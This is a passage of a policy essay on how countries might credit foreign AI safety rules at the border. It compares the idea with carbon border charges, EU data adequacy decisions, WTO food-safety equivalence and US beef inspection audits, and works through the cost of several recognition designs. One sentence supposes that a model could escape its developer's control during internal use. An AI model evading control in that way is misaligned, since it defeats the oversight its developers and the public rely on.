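A developer can keep its reported incident rate low by not looking for incidents or by interpreting the definitions narrowly. A government with good enforcement will probably receive more reports than one with poor enforcement, and so look worse. Foreign officials would also struggle to get the data, because California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, from 2027 and 2028 respectively. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety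 Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help them investigate incidents, but it wouldn't make rare events easier to count.

Fines are at least sums of money, but they are a poor substitute for a price. For a developer with worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros, the EU's maximum fine is 600 million euros, several hundred times California's maximum per violation. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, officials set the fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. They can fine a developer for withholding documents about a model even if the model is harmless.

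A developer that obeys the law pays no fine, however much risk its models create. If a foreign government deducted fines from a border charge, only developers that had broken the law would benefit. It could base the deduction on the maximum fine instead, but a government can write a large penalty into its law and never impose it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that enforcement in California will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If the state caught one violation in ten and always imposed the maximum fine of a million dollars, the average fine per violation would be 100,000 dollars.

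### Why a price-only rule would credit no AI regime

The EU can refuse to convert foreign regulation into a carbon price partly because, as Boute argues, verified emissions already reflect the regulation's effect. In the steel example, the standard cut the bill by 45 euros per tonne of steel by lowering verified emissions, without any deduction.

AI has no agreed equivalent of verified emissions, so refusing to credit foreign regulation would have a much larger effect than it does for carbon. Suppose a country charges each foreign developer 10 million dollars a year for access to its market and deducts only explicit prices on AI risk. A developer that follows the EU's rules on testing, security and incident reporting would pay the same 10 million dollars as a developer from a country with no AI safety rules.

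The rule could end up crediting only a country that doesn't require developers to make their models safer. If a third country taxed training compute at 2 million dollars per 10²⁶ operations and had no other AI rules, a developer that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations would pay 4 million at home. If officials accepted the tax as a price on risk, the developer would owe only 6 million at the border. Carbon pricing differs because even a weak carbon price applies to the emissions that do the damage.

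The importing country could test each foreign model itself and charge less for those that did well. Foreign safety rules would then reduce the charge to the extent that they improved the results, much as a steel standard does through E, and officials wouldn't have to judge the rules. This would be worth doing for dangers that tests can detect. But a test of the model can't show whether the developer protects it from thieves, would report an accident promptly or punishes employees who raise concerns, and regulation is often meant to change such practices.

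### Limits of the comparison with carbon

A tonne of CO2 released in Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne released in Spain, so a cut in one country makes up for an emission in the other. AI harms don't offset each other in this way. Fewer cases of AI-assisted fraud would not make up for an engineered epidemic. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't add up harms from separate incidents either. An incident that killed 60 people could fall within it, but twenty incidents that killed ten people each would not, although they would kill 200 people in total.

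Carbon accounting relies partly on convention. CBAM covers nitrous oxide from fertiliser plants and perfluorocarbons from aluminium smelters as well as CO2. Officials convert these gases into CO2 equivalents according to how much they warm the planet over 100 years, and a different period would give different figures. Governments might likewise agree on a rough scale for AI risk. But the gases all cause warming, which scientists can calculate, whereas a cyberattack and an epidemic have no common physical effect.

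Governments and companies can price a risk even when it is rare. Insurers set premiums for hurricanes, and Christoph points to bank regulators, who require more capital for riskier loans. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal to adapt financial regulation to AI, would borrow standardised factor tables. Like CBAM's default values, such a table could give officials a figure for each type of model when they lacked better data. But insurers and banks calibrate their figures using long records of losses, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. The factors would therefore mostly reflect expert judgement. They could still help set priorities, but they would be hard to defend as the basis for a charge.

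Even an accurate price might be the wrong instrument. *Policy Design Issues for Border Carbon Adjustments* (Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, 2026) explains that a border adjustment aims to equalise the carbon price that foreign and domestic producers pay. This is reasonable for steel because one shipment adds very little to global warming, so the EU can accept dirty steel as long as someone pays for the emissions. But if a model can help its users make a biological weapon, a payment doesn't make it less dangerous. Governments don't let airlines pay extra to fly unsafe aircraft. For severe risks, a country would want to require safeguards or keep the model out, and a charge could at most give developers a further reason to improve.

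Some of the danger also arises where a developer builds a model, before anyone else can use it, because someone could steal the model or it could escape the developer's control during internal use. Carbon emissions also occur at the foreign plant, but they have already happened by the time the steel reaches the border, so a verifier can measure them, whereas a model kept for internal use may never reach a border.

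California and New York require large developers to report regularly on catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU's law depends more on whether a model is put on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their market release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law's duties can apply to a model used internally if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. But the EU would have little power over a developer that did all its work abroad and sold nothing in Europe.

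For models that developers do sell, a large market's rules may influence developers more than CBAM influences steelmakers. A Chinese steelmaker can supply Europe from its cleanest plant and leave the others unchanged. Training a leading AI model is very expensive and copying it is cheap, so a developer usually wants to sell the same model everywhere. If a large market requires it to change how it trains the model, users elsewhere get the changed version too. The developer can still apply some safeguards, such as a filter on users' requests, in only one country, or sell a weaker model there.

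This influence is weakest over models that anyone can download. A developer that publishes a model's weights abroad needs no importer, so officials have no shipment to stop or invoice to check. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that uneven adoption of AI rules creates regulatory havens, much as uneven carbon pricing causes leakage. It argues that a common baseline among the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do much to deter developers from moving to these havens. A steel plant that moves to a carbon haven adds its emissions to a global total, whereas a single dangerous model released from an AI haven could cause a catastrophe in countries that never allowed it onto their markets.

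## How a foreign AI regime could be credited without a price

Without a foreign price to deduct, a country can still credit foreign AI safety rules, but its officials must judge either the rules or what developers do under them. Governments already make such judgements in other fields through equivalence findings, formal decisions that another country's rules protect people well enough to accept in place of their own. The EU has made such findings on privacy since 2000, and WTO members have had rules for making them on food since 1995.

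### Personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts transfers of personal data out of Europe. The Commission can lift most of the restrictions for a country by issuing an adequacy decision. A decision can also cover a single territory, one sector of an economy or an international organisation (Rijo 2026, *Explaining data adequacy*). The law requires the protection there to be "essentially equivalent" to that in EU law.

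The Commission studies the country's domestic law and international commitments without reducing them to a score. Besides privacy rules for companies, it must consider when intelligence services can get the data, whether people can enforce their rights in court, and whether an independent authority supervises compliance.

The EU's Court of Justice has twice overturned Commission decisions that accepted American privacy protections. In 2000 the Commission accepted Safe Harbour, under which American companies promised to follow certain privacy principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained that American law did not protect his data from the government, and the Court annulled the decision in October 2015. The Commission accepted a successor, Privacy Shield, in 2016, and the Court annulled that too in July 2020. According to *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250*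 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020), American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary, and Europeans had no rights they could enforce against the authorities in court. The Commission had relied on an American ombudsperson to handle complaints, but nothing guaranteed the ombudsperson's independence or power to bind the intelligence services.

In both cases, companies' promises could not protect data from the government. Similarly, a country could have strict AI safety rules for developers and a government that is free to suspend those rules.

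The Commission's third decision on the United States, from 2023, is now in doubt too. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces companies' privacy promises. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the agency is no longer independent, although the Commission's decision relies on its independence 259 times. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that officials on both sides see no practical effect on enforcement. Even if they are right, more than 3,700 organisations depend on a decision that could be undermined by a change in American constitutional law.

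Companies can use standard contract clauses approved by the Commission to transfer data to a country without an adequacy decision. Before any transfer, the sender and the recipient must check that the country's law lets them comply with the clauses, so thousands of companies have to assess foreign surveillance law themselves. The Court upheld the use of these clauses in 2020, though it accepted that a contract cannot bind a foreign government.

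### Food safety

The WTO's SPS Agreement covers food safety and animal and plant health. Under Article 4, an importing country must accept an exporting country's different rules if the exporter "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importer's chosen level of protection.

The exporting country has to provide scientific and technical evidence and give the importing country's officials reasonable access for inspections and tests. Under guidelines in the WTO's *Major Decisions and Documents* (2018), the importing country should explain what risk its rule addresses, state the level of protection it wants, and normally respond within six months. A request can cover one rule for one product or a whole inspection system.

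This procedure has produced only 36 recognition decisions since 1995, according to Delev and Greaves Siew (2024) in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*. They blame the structure of the obligation, which lets an importing country refuse until the exporter proves its case, as regulators who don't trust each other often do. Domestic farmers who face cheaper imports may also press their government to refuse.

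Delev and Greaves Siew also argue that if the importing country's own rules fall short of its official target, the exporter should only have to match what those rules actually achieve. Otherwise a country could set a target that its own producers miss and use it to keep out foreign goods. AI regulators would also have to decide which standard to apply. New York, for example, is only beginning enforcement, so it could hardly demand much more from a foreign government than it achieves itself.

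Brazilian beef shows how an equivalence finding can go wrong. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) admits meat only from countries whose inspection systems it considers equivalent to its own. FSIS's *Equivalence Process Guidance* lists the steps: a written request, a document review, an on-site audit, a published proposal and a final rule. Officials then keep reviewing documents and auditing on site, according to FSIS's *Verifying the Ongoing Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems*.

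FSIS's *Final Report of an Audit Conducted in Brazil* (2017) describes six components that auditors check, including government oversight, sanitation and laboratory testing. In November 2015, auditors found poorly enforced sanitation standards at several Brazilian plants but still considered the system equivalent. In March 2017, during a bribery scandal involving Brazilian meat inspectors, FSIS began reinspecting all meat arriving from Brazil. USDA's *Perdue* (2017) reports that FSIS refused entry to 11% of the fresh beef, compared with 1% of shipments from the rest of the world. The United States suspended imports of fresh Brazilian beef in June.

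Auditors who visited nine of the 25 approved plants that spring found that Brazil had no procedures for identifying conflicts of interest between inspectors and the plants where they worked, and did not check that inspectors followed their instructions. Such failures to apply the rules are hard to detect from another country.

The United States could at least inspect the beef itself, and none of the rejected meat reached American shops. Privacy regulators have no similar safeguard, because they can't undo a foreign agency's copying of the data. AI regulators would have a partial safeguard, because they could test a model before it goes on sale, but a test won't show whether someone has stolen a copy.

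### Recognition clauses in AI laws

California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a recognition clause lets the office accept compliance with federal rules instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the federal rules must be substantially similar to California's or more rigorous. According to *AISN 63 California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*, the clause concerns incident reporting, so it would not excuse a developer from publishing a safety framework. It also covers only federal rules, so a developer gets no credit in California for reporting an incident to the EU's AI Office.

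Even for reporting, it may be hard to say which of two rules is stricter. Suppose Congress gave developers five days to report an incident, instead of California's 15, but required a report only if someone was hurt. The federal rule would be stricter on timing but would leave out some near misses that California's rule covers.

Under the EU AI Act, a foreign body can check AI systems for compliance with EU rules if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the same requirements as an EU one, or an equivalent standard (European Commission, *Article 39*). A recital links this to the EU's WTO commitments on recognising test results (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 39*).

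Article 39 recognises foreign testers, not foreign law, so products still have to meet EU requirements. It is also in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, not the one on general-purpose models. But governments could use the same approach for those models, for example by letting a foreign AI safety institute run tests that the importing country has specified.

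### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would have to write the organisation's minimum standards into law and show that it could reliably enforce them. The paper suggests judging enforcement by its outcomes, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it reviews countries' efforts against money laundering. One possible standard would require licences for large AI developers, for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

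Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting AI chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually find it hard to act together to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but here the punishment would be automatic unless they acted together to prevent it. The arrangement could unravel if one or two large markets left. A country too small to run its own AI regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

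GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* points out that a country could lose certification for failing to enforce its rules as well as for having lax ones, so the proposal avoids the mistake of judging a regime only by its statutes. But certification is all or nothing. A country that requires thorough testing but has no security rules could be refused certification just like a country with no AI law at all, and its most careful developers would lose access along with the rest.

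The import ban would also be hard to apply. Read literally, it could cover a shirt whose manufacturer planned its deliveries with an uncertified model, and customs officers would have no way of knowing that the manufacturer had used one.

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, which cites the proposal, recommends more direct supervision. National AI safety institutes would audit the models, security and governance of developers above a compute threshold, and could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. This would distinguish careful developers from careless ones in the same country, but governments would have to give outsiders much more access to their leading companies. Trager and colleagues leave inspections mainly to national regulators because they expect governments to worry that rivals will learn their companies' secrets.

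### Four ways to give credit

A single country or a small group of countries could start without a world organisation. Suppose it requires developers to test their models before release, report serious incidents and protect model weights from theft. It could treat foreign developers in four ways.

The simplest option is to apply every domestic duty to every model sold in the jurisdiction, whatever its origin, as the EU AI Act already does. Officials don't have to judge any foreign government, and foreign and domestic developers face the same rules. But a developer may have to do the same work twice in different formats, and the regulator has to supervise companies whose staff and computers are abroad, so it may miss poor security in a data centre it cannot visit. This option ignores what a developer has already done under foreign rules, much as CBAM's default values ignore what a particular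 plant has done, but an importer can avoid the default values by supplying verified data, while a developer has no such alternative.

The country could instead recognise a foreign regime one function at a time. Officials would decide separately whether the foreign rules on testing, reporting and security were good enough, and any rules they accepted would replace the domestic ones for all developers from the foreign country. One review can cover many companies, but it takes experts, audits and repeated checks. It also misses differences between developers and, if officials read only the law, any waivers.

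Officials would have to reduce a foreign AI regime's credit to account for any waivers it grants, much as CBAM subtracts free allowances and rebates from the foreign carbon price. But they couldn't simply count the waivers, because a single waiver for a model that can design viruses could be disastrous, while nine for minor updates to a chatbot may not matter.

The importing country could also accept test results for a particular model from an assessor it trusts, whatever the rules in the model's home country. These results would play the same role as verified emissions do in the carbon border charge, and would give a careful developer in a badly regulated country a way to prove itself. However, each new model and major update would need new tests, and tests can't replace duties such as security and incident reporting.

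Finally, the country could grant partial credit. It would keep its full list of duties, waive those that a developer had shown it met at home, and require the rest. CBAM's deduction for foreign carbon prices works in much the same way. Regulators would need a file on each developer and help from their foreign counterparts.

Safety duties, unlike euros, can depend on one another. If a reported incident shows that a model has a dangerous ability, the domestic regulator may want to order new tests, but it can't if the report went only to a foreign agency. Crediting foreign incident reporting therefore works only if the foreign agency passes the reports on.

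### A regime with waivers and no security duty

Suppose ten developers in a foreign country each want to sell a model in the importing country. Their home government requires them to test models before release and report incidents, and it shares the reports. It has no rules on security, and it routinely waives the testing requirement, as it has for six of the ten models.

Meeting the importing country's duties costs each developer 4 million euros for testing, 1 million for reporting and 10 million for security. Developers can't reuse work they did at home unless the importing country accepts it. None of the ten developers would protect its model's weights properly without a legal duty. The four tests that took place were as good as the importing country's own.

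| Design | Added cost to the ten developers (million euros) | Models sold without testing | Models with poorly protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domestic duties | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Function by function, judged by the law alone | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| Function by function, with waivers counted | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence about the model | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Partial credit | 124 | 0 | 0 |

If all domestic duties apply, each of the ten developers spends 15 million euros. Four repeat tests they have already done, and all ten report incidents twice. This duplication costs 26 million euros and does not make any model safer.

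Under function-by-function recognition, officials accept the foreign reporting rules and impose their own security rules. If they read only the foreign law on testing, they accept that too, and six untested models go on sale. If they also count the waivers, they reject the foreign testing rules, and the four developers that did test their models have to test them again.

Evidence about the model is by far the cheapest design because the four developers whose models have already been tested only hand over their results, and the other six spend 4 million euros each on tests. But it leaves all ten models open to theft. If the country added a security duty, the total cost would rise to 124 million euros, the same as under partial credit.

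With partial credit, the four tested developers each spend 10 million euros on security, and the other six each spend 14 million on testing and security. The total is 16 million less than under function-by-function recognition with waivers counted. Partial credit is therefore cheaper overall unless checking ten developers' records costs regulators at least 16 million euros more than reviewing the foreign regime once.

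The difference is larger when waivers are rare. If the foreign government had waived testing for only one model, officials judging the whole regime would have to either let in that untested model or make nine developers repeat their tests at a cost of 36 million euros, whereas partial credit would avoid both outcomes.

Partial credit also works when a government keeps its waivers secret. A developer that never tested its model has no results to show, so it gets no credit, much as an importer without proof of payment can't deduct a carbon price.

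It offers less protection against corruption of the kind suspected in Brazil, since officials might certify tests that never took place. If two of the four test reports were false and the importing country retested one model at random, it would have a 50% chance of picking a model with a false report. Retesting two models would raise the chance of including at least one to 83%. The two retests would cost 8 million euros, at 4 million each, and partial credit would still be cheaper than refusing to recognise any foreign testing.

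On these assumptions, partial credit with spot checks is the best of the designs, with all domestic duties applying to any developer that can't prove what it did in its home country. This design would look worse if foreign regulators refused to share records, or if the two countries' tests differed so much that officials had to argue about each one. A small country with few AI specialists might then do better to apply its own duties to everyone.

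### Whether judgement invites political favour

The strongest objection to crediting foreign rules without a number is that a government can favour its friends. If an ally waived testing for six models in ten and a rival for only one in ten, officials could still call the ally's waivers sensible flexibility and the rival's a loophole. CBAM's deduction leaves less room for such favouritism because officials calculate it from payment records.

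Governments have reasons both to recognise foreign regimes too readily and to refuse them wrongly. The Commission was under pressure to keep data flowing to the United States, and noyb says the Commission's 2023 decision largely copied the two the Court had annulled. In food safety, producers press governments to refuse recognition. AI would combine both pressures, since a government may want access to an ally's best models while protecting its own developers from other foreign competitors. Trager and colleagues also worry that governments might use a certifying body for political ends, and want its board to include technical experts and countries without leading AI companies.

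Published criteria would limit this discretion. For example, a country could announce that it won't recognise a foreign testing regime if the regulator waived tests for more than one in ten new models over the past year. Under this rule, the ally would fail and the rival would pass. Officials would only have to count waivers, not measure risk. A foreign government could respond by granting fewer waivers but allowing shorter tests, so officials would still need some discretion and would have to explain how they used it.

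Written reasons let courts and other countries check a decision. When the Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield, it drew on the Commission's own findings about American surveillance. FSIS publishes its audit reports and attaches the foreign government's response. Reasons also make unequal treatment easier to challenge. Delev and Greaves Siew argue that a food exporter that provides as much evidence as an already recognised country can demand a legitimate justification if it is refused. The WTO's Appellate Body counted the lack of written reasons among the faults of the American shrimp ban.

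Court challenges are slow. Safe Harbour lasted 15 years before the Court annulled it, and Privacy Shield lasted four. Developers could release many generations of AI models in that time. Recognition decisions therefore need review dates, and preferably expiry dates. The GDPR requires the Commission to review adequacy decisions at least every four years, but a decision stays in force unless the Commission withdraws it or the Court annuls it. In July 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked the Commission to review the American decision after the Supreme Court ruling. Duball reports that the Commission was still assessing the matter in November. If the decision had had an expiry date, the Commission would have had to defend it by then.

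Officials will hesitate to let a decision expire if that would cut off thousands of companies. Partial credit also helps here, because less depends on each decision. In the example, a developer that lost its credit for incident reporting would have to spend another million euros but could keep selling its model.

Delev and Greaves Siew also recommend leaving scientific assessments to bodies free from political interference, such as the European Food Safety Authority. For AI, a safety institute could assess the foreign regime and publish its advice, and ministers who disagreed would have to explain why.

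Security findings would be the hardest to publish, because a detailed account of how a foreign developer protects its model weights, or fails to, would help anyone trying to steal them. Officials would have to publish only a short conclusion and show the evidence in confidence to a court or an independent reviewer. A country refused recognition on security grounds would then find it harder to tell whether the reasons were technical or political.
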